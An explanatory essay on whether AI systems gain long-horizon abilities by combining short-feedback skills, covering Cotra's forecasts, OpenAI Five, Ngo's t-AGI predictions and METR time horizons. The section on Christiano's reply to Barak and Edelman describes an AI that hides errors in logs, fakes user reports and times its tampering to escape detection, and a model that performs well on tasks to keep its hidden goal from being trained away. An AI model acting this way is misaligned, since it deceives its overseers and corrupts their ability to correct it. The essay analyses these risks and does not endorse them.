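# How AI capabilities combine from narrow skills into long-horizon projects

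## What short feedback and long projects mean, and the claim that links them

AI developers train a model by giving it exercises, scoring the results and adjusting the model so that it scores better. Some exercises can be scored within seconds, such as writing a short piece of code, which can be checked by running tests. For a project like starting a company, it takes years to find out whether it succeeded. AI researchers disagree about what this difference means for the order in which AI systems gain abilities. One influential view is that systems first master tasks with quick feedback and later combine those skills to carry out long projects with other AI systems and with people.

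In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*, Paul Christiano (2022), who works on AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems do what people intend, argued that early AI systems would probably do impressive technological work after training on "smaller tasks with shorter feedback loops". They would combine those abilities in large collaborative projects, with many humans at first and fewer as automation spread. Christiano was replying to Eliezer Yudkowsky, who had dismissed the idea that AI systems could practise safe tasks millions of times and then safely apply the skill to something like building nanotechnology.

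The view bundles a claim about learning, a claim about combination and a claim about harm, and each can fail while the others stand.

The claim about learning is that AI systems get good at short-feedback tasks, where a result comes back within seconds to hours, before they get good at long-horizon projects, meaning work of days to years whose steps depend on one another. Read loosely, this is close to a truism, because a month's project contains thousands of minute-long steps, and a system that does them badly will fail at the project too. A more useful test compares tasks of the same length with different feedback delays. If AI systems did as well at a day of work whose quality shows only a year later as at a day of work that a program scores immediately, the claim would be wrong, because feedback would have no bearing on the order.

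The claim is that AI systems complete long projects through skill composition, which means solving a new task by combining skills learned separately. Some of these are atomic skills, as small as one arithmetic operation or one kind of edit. It would count against the claim if a system had every component skill and plenty of time, but still failed at a long project until its developers trained it on whole projects of that length.

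The claim about harm is that it follows the same order, so AI systems do damage with short skills before they do it with long plans. Christiano argued that before any AI could overpower humanity with nanotechnology, other AI systems would either have killed people in "more boring ways" or have radically advanced research. He added that training constantly favours impressive results, which works against any system that hides what it can do. A very large harm with no smaller, similar harms before it would be evidence against his view. But he does not treat gradual progress as a guarantee, and he writes in the same post that there is a good chance an AI catastrophe would look like an abrupt coup.

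### How a model learns from feedback

Training starts with pre-training, in which developers feed a model billions or trillions of examples, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. A language model is trained to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) from the text so far. The right answer is the token that comes next in the text, so nobody has to grade the predictions. The model gets feedback on every prediction, and the training software adjusts its weights (the strengths of its internal connections) slightly to make the right token more likely.

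Reinforcement learning comes afterwards. The model attempts a task, a person or a program scores the attempt, and the software adjusts the weights to make rewarded behaviour more likely. A checkable task is one that a program can score, as is often possible in mathematics and code.

If a model attempts a coding problem eight times and passes the tests twice, its average score is 0.25, counting a pass as 1 and a failure as 0. One common method subtracts that average from each attempt's score, which gives +0.75 for a pass and −0.25 for a failure (before some rescaling), and applies the same figure to every token in the attempt. In the survey *From Reasoning to Agentic*, Zhang (2026) calls this a crude approximation that still works for shorter attempts.

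This method works less well for agents, which are models that act in many steps, using tools to run code or browse the web, for example. An agent runs inside a harness (often called a "scaffold"), the software that runs the loop of actions, connects the tools, stores notes and, in a team of agents, gives each one its share of the work. A single written answer runs from about 500 tokens to 30,000 or more, by Zhang's figures, while an agent's attempt can take more than 100 turns and several hundred thousand tokens, often with one verdict at the end. If an attempt fails because of one wrong tool call at turn 3, the method penalises the dozens of correct steps that followed as much as the mistake. If an attempt succeeds despite a mistake, the method rewards the mistake too.

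This is the problem of credit assignment: working out which of many steps earned the reward. The quantity that trainers would like to know for each step is its advantage,

A = Q − V,

where V is the reward to expect from the situation before the step and Q is the reward to expect once the agent has taken it. Say the agent had a 60% chance of success before turn 3 and a 10% chance after the bad call. The call has an advantage of −0.5. Competent later steps that leave the chance at 10% have an advantage of zero, and deserve no blame.

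Q and V are hard to estimate. The direct way is to go back to turn 3, try something else, play the task out to the end and repeat until the averages settle. This takes minutes for a one-minute exercise, but each replay of a month-long project takes most of a month, and somebody has to restore the files, accounts and web pages to their earlier state. Zhang constructs a small example to show that without such restoration, or strong assumptions in its place, a log of the text, the actions and the outcome may not be enough to tell even whether a step helped or hurt. Trainers can also score the intermediate steps, but they then need a reliable way to tell good half-finished work from bad, and for much long work nobody has one.

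### What practice costs

Suppose a developer has a million hours of agent time for practice, and the agents work at human speed. A working month is about 167 hours, the figure quoted in *Beyond The Last Horizon*, an essay by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. A million hours is then enough for 60 million attempts at a one-minute task or about 6,000 attempts at a month-long project.

| Length of one attempt | Attempts in a million hours | Successive rounds in one week of non-stop running |
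|---|---|---|
| One minute | 60,000,000 | 10,080 |
| One hour | 1,000,000 | 168 |
| One working day (8 hours) | 125,000 | 21 |
| One working month (167 hours) | about 6,000 | 1 |
| One working year (2,004 hours) | about 500 | none (a round takes about 12 weeks) |

Successive rounds matter because a model improves only when the software adjusts it, and the next attempts start from the adjusted version. Running 6,000 copies side by side finishes the month-long attempts in a week, but the developer makes only one well-informed adjustment in that time. With one-minute tasks, the same copies could have gone through 10,000 adjustments. At five times human speed, the developer gets 300 million short attempts and 30,000 long ones, which is still a ratio of 10,000 to 1. Faster agents also don't shorten some waits, such as those for a customer's reply or a cell culture.

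The philosopher Toby Ord measures the same scarcity in bits, in the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025). One bit is the information in a yes-or-no answer when both answers were equally likely. A model can learn up to about 16 bits from predicting a token early in pre-training, and perhaps 3 later. A pass-or-fail attempt yields at most one bit, however long it runs, and only yields that much when the model succeeds half the time. Ord guesses that a model uses a million tokens to attempt a software task that takes a person about an hour and a half. At that length, reinforcement learning provides roughly a millionth as much information per unit of computation as pre-training.

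The 6,000 month-long attempts in the table convey at most 6,000 bits, the size of 750 characters of plain text. A success rate of one in a hundred is more realistic for a project beyond the model's present ability, and at that rate the total falls below 500 bits.

Ord calls these figures ceilings. Partial marks would raise them, and a bit that tells a model whether its work succeeded may be far more useful than many bits about the wording of a hasty internet comment. Another reason for caution is that people learn to run a month-long project well without practising on 6,000 of them. The arithmetic implies that direct practice on long projects is inefficient for a learner that needs many examples, as current models do. It doesn't settle whether skills learned on short tasks will combine to fill the gap.

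### Length, running time, delay and checking

Arguments about long tasks often conflate four quantities: how long the task takes a person, how long the AI runs, how long feedback takes to arrive, and how easy the result is to check.

Task length is usually measured in human time. METR, an organisation that tests what AI systems can do, reports a model's time horizon, which is the length of task, in human expert time, that the model completes with a stated probability. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warns that this is not the time an AI can work alone. Agents typically finish the tasks they succeed at several times faster than people do, so a two-hour task may take an agent much less than two hours.

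METR also doesn't count a task as long just because it contains many short ones. Solving 1,000 separate one-hour maths problems is a one-hour task done 1,000 times, because 1,000 people (or copies of a model) could work on them in parallel. Searching ten million words for one fact isn't a long task either, for the same reason. METR's typical long task is debugging a complex system, where each fix exposes new problems that make sense only to someone who remembers what has already failed.

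The delay before feedback is separate from the length of a task. An employer may choose whom to hire in an hour and learn only a year later whether the choice was good. A large program may take a year to write, which makes it long by METR's measure, but the programmer can run tests after every edit. Because feedback is quick through nearly the whole project, it is a poor test of whether short-feedback skills extend to slow-feedback work.

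Quick feedback also doesn't make work easy to check. A reader can react to an essay within minutes, but no program can settle whether the essay is good. Slow feedback can still be clear, as when a drug trial takes years and ends in a definite answer. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* treats software engineering work that can be verified easily and with few resources as a separate class with its own forecast, whatever the work's length. METR acknowledges that its own tasks are limited to work with clear success criteria that a program can evaluate. Most jobs involve other people and standards that no program can score. An AI system's success at long, checkable tasks is therefore evidence that it can handle length, but much weaker evidence that it can do work whose results are disputed or take a long time to judge.

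### Rival pictures of how long work becomes possible

The simplest alternative to the idea that narrow skills combine is that models must train on long tasks to do them. Ajeya Cotra gave the reasoning in a 2020 forecasting report quoted by the AI Futures Project. She defined the effective horizon length as the amount of data a model must process before anyone can tell whether a small change to the model improved it. This amount grows when consequences take longer to play out and when true feedback is sparse. Richard Ngo (2023), in *Clarifying and predicting AGI*, adds that long tasks take more calendar time, so developers collect less data, and that the longer an attempt runs, the further the model strays from the situations in its training.

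This strongly affects estimates of how much computation transformative AI will need, as a comment under Ngo's post by the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo shows. He thought that people who expect to need "lots and lots of long-horizon training" put the figure at something like 10^36 operations. His own figure was about 10^29, ten million times less, because he expected mostly shorter tasks plus a little fine-tuning on longer ones to be enough. He counted Christiano among the people with the higher figure, which fits Christiano's own sentence only if the combining happens across a whole project team and no single system has to learn the long task. If direct training is the right picture, ability at long tasks should grow with the supply of long training tasks, and extra practice on one-minute tasks should improve it little.

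Another possibility is that general ability grows and the length of a task hardly matters. The AI Futures Project observes that human skill looks "horizon-agnostic": a poor programmer can write neither short programs nor long ones, and a good programmer can write both. People manage long projects with ordinary skills plus meta-skills, such as learning a new skill or knowing which one to use. The group argues that once people have these, going from year-long tasks to 100,000-year ones should take fewer new skills than going from one-second tasks to day-long ones did. Yudkowsky may hold a starker view. One commenter on Christiano's post reads Yudkowsky as saying that practice on weak tasks either leaves a system too weak for the great feat or gives it a general core of intelligence, at which point it becomes deadly.

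On this view, a model that mastered week-long projects would soon master year-long ones without special training. The argument relies heavily on an analogy with humans, which the AI Futures Project itself gives reason to doubt. Evolution has selected for the pursuit of long-term goals for hundreds of millions of years, and people learn from far fewer examples than models do.

In the remaining picture, the model has the short skills, and a harness or a human manager outside it joins them together by splitting up the project, keeping the notes, noticing failures and deciding what comes next. In *The Horizon Gap*, a survey of 1,547 papers, Chen, Wang and Qu (2026) point out that a harness can summarise as it goes, so that a model that takes in only a little text at a time can still complete a long task. They list how to divide credit between model and harness among the field's most consequential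 open measurement problems. An experimenter can investigate this by keeping the model fixed and changing what surrounds it.

Christiano's sentence is compatible with substantial outside structure, since it starts with large projects involving many people. The disagreement is over his expectation that the number of people will shrink. If managing a long project is slow-feedback work that is hard to check and hard to practise, then training on short tasks is less likely to teach an AI the manager's job than any other job on the project.

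## 2018 to 2023: the first arguments and the first dated predictions

In June 2018 OpenAI announced that OpenAI Five, a team of five neural networks, had begun to beat amateur teams at Dota 2, a video game in which two teams of five players fight for about 45 minutes to destroy each other's base. A game involves about 20,000 decisions, whereas Go usually ends within 150 moves. Researchers had generally expected games this long to need a new method, such as hierarchical reinforcement learning, in which one part of a system chooses a goal and another uses short, learned skills to reach it. OpenAI (2018) had expected this too, but its system had no hierarchy. It used an existing algorithm and practiced for about 180 years of game time a day, or some two million games.

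### How OpenAI Five came to plan minutes ahead

The algorithm trained the networks to maximise future rewards, with later rewards counting for less. Every step of delay multiplied a reward's weight by the discount factor γ, a number just below 1. A step lasted 0.133 seconds, so the delay after which a reward had lost half its weight was

half-life = 0.133 × ln 2 / (−ln γ) seconds.

During training, OpenAI raised γ from 0.998 to 0.9997, which lengthened the half-life from 46 seconds to about five minutes. The longest half-life in the paper that introduced the algorithm had been half a second. Small changes in γ have a large effect because discounting compounds over thousands of steps. The reward for capturing a tower five minutes from now counts for about 1% of its full value at the lower setting and about half at the higher one. With a half-life of 46 seconds, the agent therefore has almost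 no reason to give up gold now for a position that brings rewards in five minutes.

The final system beat the world champions, Team OG, two games to none in April 2019. In *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Berner, Brockman and colleagues (2019) measure the horizon as the length of a step divided by 1 − γ, which is about 1.4 times the half-life. On that measure, the horizon grew from 60 seconds to 840 over the training run. They also took a skilled agent trained at a horizon of 180 seconds and continued its training at several others. Longer horizons produced a better player, up to the longest they tried (6 to 12 minutes), though the gains shrank.

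The agent could learn from a game before it ended. The machines playing the games sent off about 34 seconds of play at a time, and the agent's own estimate of the reward still to come (the V of the previous section) stood in for the rest of the game. As that estimate improves, the effect of a win or loss spreads back through the game, one fragment at a time. An agent can therefore learn long plans from quick feedback, provided it can predict well from unfinished work.

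This was good evidence that one network could learn to act for rewards many minutes away without anyone first dividing the game into skills. It is much weaker evidence that separately learned skills combine, because OpenAI Five practised on complete games from the beginning. The experiments also don't establish that the horizon had to start short. The experiment comparing horizons used agents that were already skilled, and a second full training run, called Rerun, started at 180 seconds and surpassed the original system with a horizon that never exceeded 360 seconds.

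The order in which the skills appeared is also mixed evidence. At first the heroes (the players' characters) wandered aimlessly. They learned to gather gold within hours, adopted basic human strategies within days, and later still attacked together as a team of five. But the June 2018 version was only about as good as a median player at last-hitting, which means landing the final blow on a unit to collect its gold, while its choice of objectives matched a common professional strategy. Last-hitting gives feedback almost at once, so if skills with quick feedback always came first, that version should have been better at last-hitting than at choosing objectives.

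People also supplied some of the structure. OpenAI's programmers scripted the order in which heroes bought items and learned abilities, and they limited the game to 17 of its 117 heroes. They rewarded the agent for winning, but also for intermediate results such as kills and gold. In an experiment on a simpler one-against-one version of the game, they rewarded only wins and losses. The agent still learned from this delayed feedback, but it trained about ten times more slowly and levelled off at the standard of a semi-professional, below their best agent. Forecasters next tried to estimate how much training delayed feedback would require for tasks much longer than a game.

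### The price Cotra put on a longer horizon

Ajeya Cotra, then an analyst at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, built the most detailed forecasting model. In her 2020 draft report on "biological anchors", she estimated when developers could afford to train a transformative model, meaning one whose copies would change the world as much as the Industrial Revolution did. She used the human brain to estimate how much computation such a model would use, and past machine learning to estimate how many examples it would need. She also needed the effective horizon length, which is how much data it takes to tell whether a small change to the model helped.

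Cotra explained the idea to the interviewer Daniel Filan (2021) by asking what counts as one data point. For a language model it may be a single word. For a model playing StarCraft, another strategy game, it may be a ten-minute game, and for a student it may be an hour on a hard mathematics problem followed by a look at the answers in the back of the book. For an animal under natural selection, it is a lifetime. The training cost in arithmetic operations is then

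C = F × H × N,

where F is the number of operations the model performs per second of experience, H is the horizon in seconds, and N is the number of data points, which grows with the size of the model.

Cotra's central estimate for the brain was about 10^15 operations per second, and she thought a transformative model would have to be about ten times larger, so F is around 10^16. If N is 10^14, for illustration, and feedback comes every second, training takes 10^30 operations. Feedback once an hour requires 3,600 times as many, and feedback once a year requires about 3 × 10^37. The total grows because each example takes longer to produce, while the size of the model and the number of examples stay the same.

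In Cotra's report, uncertainty about the horizon spanned nine orders of magnitude. Epoch AI, a research group that studies AI trends, summarises her three cases as follows, with seconds converted here into more familiar units.

| Case | Effective horizon | Central estimate of training cost | Weight Cotra gave it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 1 second to 17 minutes | about 10^32 operations | 15% |
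| Medium | 17 minutes to 12 days | about 3 × 10^34 | 30% |
| Long | 12 days to 32 years | about 10^37 | 20% |

Cotra assigned the remaining 35% to other biology-based estimates and to the chance that every estimate was too low. The long case requires about 100,000 times as much training compute as the short one. Cotra considered the horizon the largest source of uncertainty in the model, and her median date for transformative AI was 2050.

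Cotra treated the horizon separately from ordinary noise because a long horizon means waiting for steps that happen in sequence. An image classifier told only half the time whether it was right would need more images, but it could process them all in parallel. With a pot of coffee, someone has to watch several steps in sequence before knowing whether the attempt worked, however clear the result is. Trainers can shorten that wait with proxy rewards, as OpenAI did with gold and kills in Dota. She also thought horizons were getting longer. The discount rates for Atari games in 2015 implied a horizon of 7 seconds, while those for Dota and StarCraft in 2020 implied 5 to 10 minutes.

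Two years later, in *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines*, Cotra (2022) moved her median to about 2040 and put the chance of transformative AI at 15% by 2030, 35% by 2036 and 60% by 2050. Short-horizon training had come to seem more promising to her, which in her model directly lowers the cost of training. She had also lowered the bar for what counts as transformative, and AI had progressed surprisingly fast. The revision therefore only partly supports the view that short-horizon training can achieve a lot. The original model also had other errors that pushed its forecast later. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* reports an analysis showing that Cotra underestimated the yearly growth in effective computing power. If AI arrives earlier than her model implied, faster growth in effective computing power could explain it just as well as short horizons could.

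### Ngo's chief executive

Richard Ngo's 2020 essay series *AGI safety from first principles* (AGI stands for artificial general intelligence) gave a different argument for the importance of training on short tasks. He distinguished systems that developers train directly on each task from systems that handle new tasks by generalising from what they have already learned. Direct training can work for a game or for translation, but not for a chief executive's job, because each attempt takes years and no company would let a system fail thousands of times while it learned. If an AI ever runs a company well, Ngo argued, it will mostly be because it carried over skills from shorter tasks with more training data.

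OpenAI Five could play two million practice games a day because Dota is software and runs on as many machines as a developer can pay for. Nobody can copy and restart a company's customers, rivals and staff in the same way, and the argument depends on that difference. A good enough simulation of a business would weaken it, and so would a large record of executives' decisions for a model to imitate.

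The argument also explains how the ability would arise but leaves open whether it will. People do generalise in this way, but they start the job after decades of dealing with other people over months and years, experience that a model trained on hour-long exercises lacks. Cotra's long-horizon case applies if generalisation fails and developers have to pay for direct training. Her short-horizon case is close to what Ngo expected.

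### The t-AGI scale and its predictions

Ngo turned the idea into a scale in *Clarifying and predicting AGI*, published in 2023. A system is a t-AGI if it beats most human experts on most cognitive tasks when the experts have time t for each one. The AI itself can take any amount of time. He gave these examples:

| Time the expert gets | Tasks at which the system must win |
|---|---|
| 1 second | Recognising objects, quick trivia, judging whether a sentence is grammatical |
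| 1 minute | Questions about a short text, looking up facts, blurring an image in an editor |
| 1 hour | Exams, short articles, diagnosing patients, online errands |
| 1 day | Insightful essays, business negotiations, new apps, reviewing scientific papers |
| 1 month | Founding a startup, supervising large projects, an operating system, new scientific discoveries |
| 1 year | Basically everything |

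The scale stops at a year because Ngo thought people can nearly always break longer projects, such as the proof of Fermat's last theorem, into parts that don't require an understanding of the whole. He assumed that a system able to do any year of work would need no new kind of ability for longer projects. He also extended the scale to groups, so that a system could be compared with n experts working together for time t. When he thought about superintelligence, he typically pictured a system that could beat all 8 billion people working together for a year.

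In 2023 he judged that existing systems were 1-second AGIs, close to 1-minute AGIs and a couple of years from 1-hour AGIs. He then made ten predictions for the end of 2025, each with a probability above 50%, and named four kinds of work in which the best humans would still be ahead. His real guess for most of them was two years, but he added nine months because other people would apply different standards. He gave no test for several of the predictions, so the verdicts below involve judgement.

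| Prediction for the end of 2025 | Verdict | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Human-level awareness of being a neural network and of how its actions affect the world | Partly met | Leading models could describe what they were and often recognised tests, but they misjudged their own abilities |
| Better multi-step plans than any one human, averaged over many fields | Undecided | Ngo's example was business plans for all of a consultancy's clients, and there was no accepted test of that kind |
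| Better than most peer reviewers | Undecided | Models wrote useful reviews, but scientists don't agree on how to score a review |
| Design, code and distribute whole apps, except the most complex | Met | Coding agents could build and publish simple apps from a written request |
| Beat any human at any 10-minute computer task in a typical office job | Missed | Agents still made mistakes with ordinary websites, forms and desktop programs |
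| Award-winning short stories and publishable 50,000-word books | Partly met | Largely AI-written short fiction had won a prize, but the case for whole books was weaker |
| Coherent five-minute films | Missed, unless people helped | Video models usually produced clips of seconds, which people selected and joined |
| Pass the 2023 tests of autonomous replication run by the evaluator ARC | Undecided | Models had become much better at the component tasks, but evaluators had largely moved on to newer tests |
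| 5% of American adults report several romantic or sexual exchanges with a chatbot, and 1% a strong attachment | Probably met | Surveys found widespread use of romantic chatbots, though with differently worded questions |
| Clear cases of agents cooperating without training for it | Undecided | Agents did share work, but a harness usually gave them their roles |
| Humans still better at novels | Held | The best human novelists remained ahead |
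| Humans still better at pursuing a plan over several days | Held | Agents lost track or repeated mistakes when left alone that long |
| Humans still better at scientific breakthroughs, though AI will have proved at least one new theorem | Held, including the exception | AI systems had contributed new mathematical results, but people still led research |
| Humans still better at typical manual labour | Held | Robots could not match people across ordinary manual jobs |

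Ngo gave each of the ten predictions at least even odds, and the record is middling. Two came true, two partly came true, two failed, and nobody can settle the other four. At the long end of the scale, all four of Ngo's predictions that humans would keep their advantages held to the deadline.

The more useful result is that two of Ngo's predictions came out in the wrong order. Ngo's scale puts making an app at a day and a 10-minute office task between a minute and an hour, but AI systems managed simple apps first. Code can be run and tested, and a developer can restart a coding exercise from a clean copy as often as necessary. Booking something on an unfamiliar website offers fewer chances to test and retry. This fits the claim that the speed and ease of feedback determine the order, and it counts against the idea that task length alone does. The evidence isn't conclusive, because models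 also had a huge amount of existing code to learn from and had to operate most office software through a screen designed for people. Ngo also required AI to beat any human at any task, a much higher standard than producing a working app.

The films also show that a model's short skills can be combined outside the model. A model could make each clip, and a person with an editing program could turn the clips into a film.

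### Kokotajlo's faster table

In the comments, Kokotajlo asked how long it would take before an agent could work towards a goal over several days as coherently as a typical professional. Ngo gave an answer he called "very haphazard". He put existing systems at 1 second, treated a day as roughly 10,000 seconds, and guessed that the length of time systems could manage would grow tenfold every year and a half. Several days would then be six or seven years away, around 2029 or 2030.

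Kokotajlo replied with a table of the largest t for which an AGI would exist in each year. He filled in a column for Ngo, with a question mark, and one for himself.

| Year | Ngo's view, as Kokotajlo read it (seconds) | Kokotajlo's view (seconds) |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 1 | 5 |
| 2024 | 5 | 15 |
| 2025 | 25 | 100 |
| 2026 | 100 | 2,000 |
| 2027 | 500 | infinite ("singularity") |

Ngo's column continues after 2027, growing four- or fivefold a year until it reaches a million seconds (about 12 days) in 2032. Kokotajlo's grows faster each year because he expected that systems really good at all 2,000-second tasks (about half an hour) would need only a bit more scaling and tuning to manage much longer ones. He also expected such systems to do a large part of AI research, which would bring 10,000-second tasks within a year and speed up research again.

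The first of these reasons is a claim about learning, and if it were false, the claim that narrow skills combine would be doubtful. The second could still be true if every increase in length needed new training, as long as AI systems helped to build that training quickly. An observer couldn't tell from a steepening curve which reason was responsible. Kokotajlo conceded that his forecast and Ngo's would not diverge strongly until it was "pretty much too late".

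METR (2026) later estimated that time horizons had risen about sixfold over nine months, equivalent to elevenfold over a year. As a rough comparison, that is well above Ngo's pace and between the increases in Kokotajlo's column for 2024 to 2025 (about sevenfold) and 2025 to 2026 (twentyfold). The levels are not comparable, because METR's method in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) used 170 tasks from software and research engineering, whereas Kokotajlo meant nearly all relevant intellectual tasks. A system can be far ahead of his column in programming but behind it in running AI research, which is the work he thought mattered.

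### Byrnes's objection: what happens during the month

Steven Byrnes, a researcher who studies the brain as a guide to AI, thought the scale measured the wrong thing. He had helped design a new type of lidar, a sensor that measures distances with laser light. He spent a month or two puzzling over how it worked and how to estimate its performance, and built up concepts that applied to that device and hardly anything else. By the end, if a colleague suggested a laser with lower peak power, he could immediately list the consequences and start working around the new problems, even though the question had never come up before.

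Byrnes argued that a person's one-second answer can draw on an ability that took months to build. On his account, a system that matches people's snap judgements on familiar subjects has learned from people who already did the thinking and wrote it down. If the system is faced with a strange machine unlike anything on the internet, joining a million of its one-second answers won't produce the understanding that a tinkerer gains by taking the machine apart for weeks. He suspected that a model can do things with knowledge in its weights that it can't do with knowledge in its context window (the text it can take in at once). He said that no context window would turn GPT-2 into GPT-3, its much larger successor.

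Ngo answered that his framework already covers the case, because a month of original lidar research is a month-long task and so requires a 1-month AGI. He thought it was unfair to test an AI on the very questions that one expert had spent months on. Byrnes replied that choosing what to explore is part of the human skill, since people who want to make money or do science get to pick the questions. Ngo said that an AI could also pose questions that no human could answer in one second. Byrnes objected that humans would fail those questions only because of the time limit, whereas if GPT-4 couldn't answer his kind of question in five minutes, it probably couldn't in a thousand years.

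Byrnes and Ngo ended closer together than they began, but still disagreed about how much month-long tasks have in common. Byrnes thought language models could soon summarise a 10,000-page book, which might take a person a month, but that a month of new lidar research was "forever beyond LLMs" without new algorithms. Ngo agreed that AI would not master all month-long tasks at once, but he expected it to master them closer together in time than someone who ignored task length would predict. He also suspected that summarising the book was harder than it looked. A model might produce a passable summary early on, but an expert with a month would work through the connections between the book's ideas and write a much better one.

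Byrnes's distinction separates two things that "combining skills" can mean. One is stringing together steps that a model already knows how to take, which a harness can do. The other is taking steps that depend on concepts that didn't exist when the work began, as in the lidar example. A harness's notes might carry such concepts forward, in which case Byrnes is wrong about the context window. Or the model might have to change its weights during the project, which would be learning on the job rather than combination in Ngo's sense. A fair test needs a problem with no close precedent, enough time to work on it, and new questions at the end to check whether the system understands the subject better than when it started.

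### Would anyone need the long-term planners?

In 2022 the computer scientists Boaz Barak and Ben Edelman asked how much the ability to do long projects would be worth, while Ngo and Cotra were asking how AI systems could learn it. Barak and Edelman accepted that AI would surpass people in many technical fields and that someone might build a system able to carry out plans over years. But they doubted that such a system would have a decisive advantage over humans who used AI systems with short-term goals.

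Barak and Edelman distinguished short-term goals from long-term ones by how people can judge the work. People can judge a bridge design, a program or a scientific paper on its merits once it is finished, so these count as short-term goals even if they take months. Nobody can judge a strategy for a company or a country with confidence until someone has carried it out. Barak and Edelman imagined two firms, one with a human chief executive and AI engineers and advisers, and the other run entirely by AI. If AI long-term planners were far superior to human ones, the all-AI firm should win easily.

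They thought extra intelligence would help less over long horizons because the world is chaotic. Weather models are much more accurate than simple averages for tomorrow but only slightly more accurate for a date weeks away, however much computing power they use. If business and politics are similar, extra intelligence helps most over medium time horizons, where engineers and doctors work. As evidence, they cited cognitive test scores of Swedish men, in which chief executives and politicians did not score notably higher than professionals in more technical jobs, though they earned more. Short-term goals also suit a training method that needs vast numbers of graded examples. They therefore expected most of AI's usefulness to come from short-term systems, which would have no long-term goal such as taking over the world. Humans could also use these systems for defence, such as by writing provably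 secure software.

Paul Christiano agreed with much of this. He also expected AI to have its comparative advantage in short, well-defined decisions, and he thought a deliberate focus on narrow systems could postpone the point at which misalignment becomes fatal. But he gave almost no weight to the evidence about chief executives. He argued that competent executives are quite smart even if they are not the very smartest people, that their work draws on years of experience, and that companies don't select them purely on ability. He would not expect firms to pay so much for people who tend to be unusually smart if intelligence made little difference to the job.

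His main objection was that AI systems could end up with long-term goals their developers didn't want. Suppose a business uses an AI to write code. Quick feedback has made the AI excellent at working with code and servers, but it is no better than a person at long-term planning. The business can judge the code by reading it and asking for explanations, which Christiano calls process-based feedback. Or it can use outcome-based feedback, which means running the code, watching the servers, seeing what users report in the first hour, and rewarding the AI for good results. Outcome-based feedback usually finds more faults, so competition pushes firms towards it.

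Training on one-hour results also rewards anything that makes the first hour look good. An AI that hides errors in the logs or fakes user reports will score well. Weeks later, the business notices that the users have gone and the figures were false. If it marks those cases as failures and trains on them, the AI can improve its score either by not tampering or by tampering only in ways that nobody will discover within those weeks. In the second case, the AI now looks weeks ahead instead of an hour, although the business only wanted good code. If investigators later find a deception that lasted a year and the business trains on that too, the AI will look even further ahead. Even without such retraining, a business that keeps discarding the systems it catches will favour any that happen to care about the longer term, since those have a reason not to get caught. Christiano "wildly" guessed a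 40% chance of a significant problem of this kind.

He estimated about a 25% chance that another route would become a serious problem that resists simple fixes. A model that had picked up an arbitrary long-term goal during training would have a reason to perform well on every short task, because poor performance would lead training to change that goal. Its scores would look the same as those of a model whose only goal was to do the task.

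These mechanisms affect the order in which harms appear, because they allow a system to have long-term goals without being good at long-term planning. Christiano's coding AI doesn't need to be good at long projects. It uses short-horizon skills, at which it may already be superhuman, to pursue a goal that extends over weeks or years. When a commenter asked how a system trained on short time scales could learn anything practical about long-term planning, Christiano replied that language models are trained to predict the next word and still have a reasonable understanding of how events unfold over long periods.

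One reader objected that firms would feel the effects of tampering in their profits and respond, as they do to dishonest employees. Christiano agreed, but worried that the cheapest response would be to train the visible problem away. Barak proposed dividing the work, so that one AI writes the code, another tries to find its bugs, and people judge each change by a concrete measure such as how fast a page loads. Christiano liked the idea and expected firms to do it, but he compared the people in charge to non-experts trying to settle a dispute between senior Amazon engineers who care only about looking good that day. He thought such disputes end well in real companies because the managers have had years to learn whom to trust.

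## 2025 to mid-2026: measuring AI by the length of the tasks it can finish

In March 2025 METR turned Ngo's idea of ranking AI systems by human working time into a measurement called the time horizon. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes people, that the model can finish with a given chance of success, usually 50%. METR plotted the horizons against the models' release dates, and by 2026 the *New York Times* was comparing the graph to Moore's law, the repeated doubling over decades of the number of transistors on a chip.

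In the AXRP podcast interview *David Rein on METR Time Horizons*, the METR researcher explained why an ordinary benchmark wasn't enough. The tasks in a benchmark tend to be about equally hard, so models go from failing most of them to passing most of them within a few years, and no single benchmark covers a longer period. Developers also like to test models on questions that very few people can answer. Models could solve mathematical olympiad problems, which made them look like geniuses by that standard, but they still struggled with errands only slightly harder than booking a flight. METR wanted to factor out expertise and measure something closer to the number of actions a task requires.

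### Timing people and testing models

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) uses 170 tasks from three collections. The shortest are 66 "software atomic actions", which take a person 1 to 30 seconds, such as picking out which of four files is a shell script. Another 97 tasks, from HCAST, take from a minute to about 30 hours. One is to fix a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation (9 minutes), and another is to speed up a program for testing trading strategies 30-fold (8 hours). The last seven, from RE-Bench, are machine-learning research problems that take about eight hours each. Every task has written instructions and a program that scores the result.

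METR hired professionals with about five years' experience, gave them the same instructions and tools as the models, and recorded their screens to prevent cheating. They made more than 800 timed attempts, which took 2,529 hours. METR defined a task's length as the geometric mean of the successful times, which limits the influence of one very slow person. For times of one, two and eight hours, the geometric mean is about two and a half hours, while the ordinary average is over three and a half. METR ignored failed attempts, which made up nearly half of the 558 attempts at HCAST and RE-Bench tasks. Researchers estimated the length of 21 tasks that had no usable time. They counted every RE-Bench problem as eight hours long and set its pass mark at the average score of people who had spent seven to nine hours on it.

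Each model then attempted each task about eight times, using a harness that let it run commands on a computer. According to its current results page, METR now launches six runs per task, and reviewers check suspicious runs for reward hacking, or scoring well by exploiting the test instead of doing the task.

### From pass rates to a horizon

METR assumes that a model's chance of success p falls smoothly as the human time t grows:

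p = σ(β(log h − log t)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)).

This is a logistic (S-shaped) curve that runs from near-certain success on very short tasks to near-certain failure on very long ones. When t equals h, the bracket is zero and p is 50%, so h is the 50% time horizon. The slope β sets how quickly the success rate falls as tasks get longer. Equivalently, the odds of success (successes per failure) are (h/t)^β.

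Software searches for the h and β that make the model's actual passes and failures most probable. Suppose a model passes a two-hour task in three runs out of eight. With β at 1, a horizon of 59 minutes implies a 33% chance of passing each run, and a horizon of 15 minutes implies 11%. The observed result is about six times as probable with the 59-minute horizon, so this task moves the estimate closer to 59 minutes than to 15. The software combines the evidence from all the tasks in this way, giving less weight to each task from a large family of similar ones.

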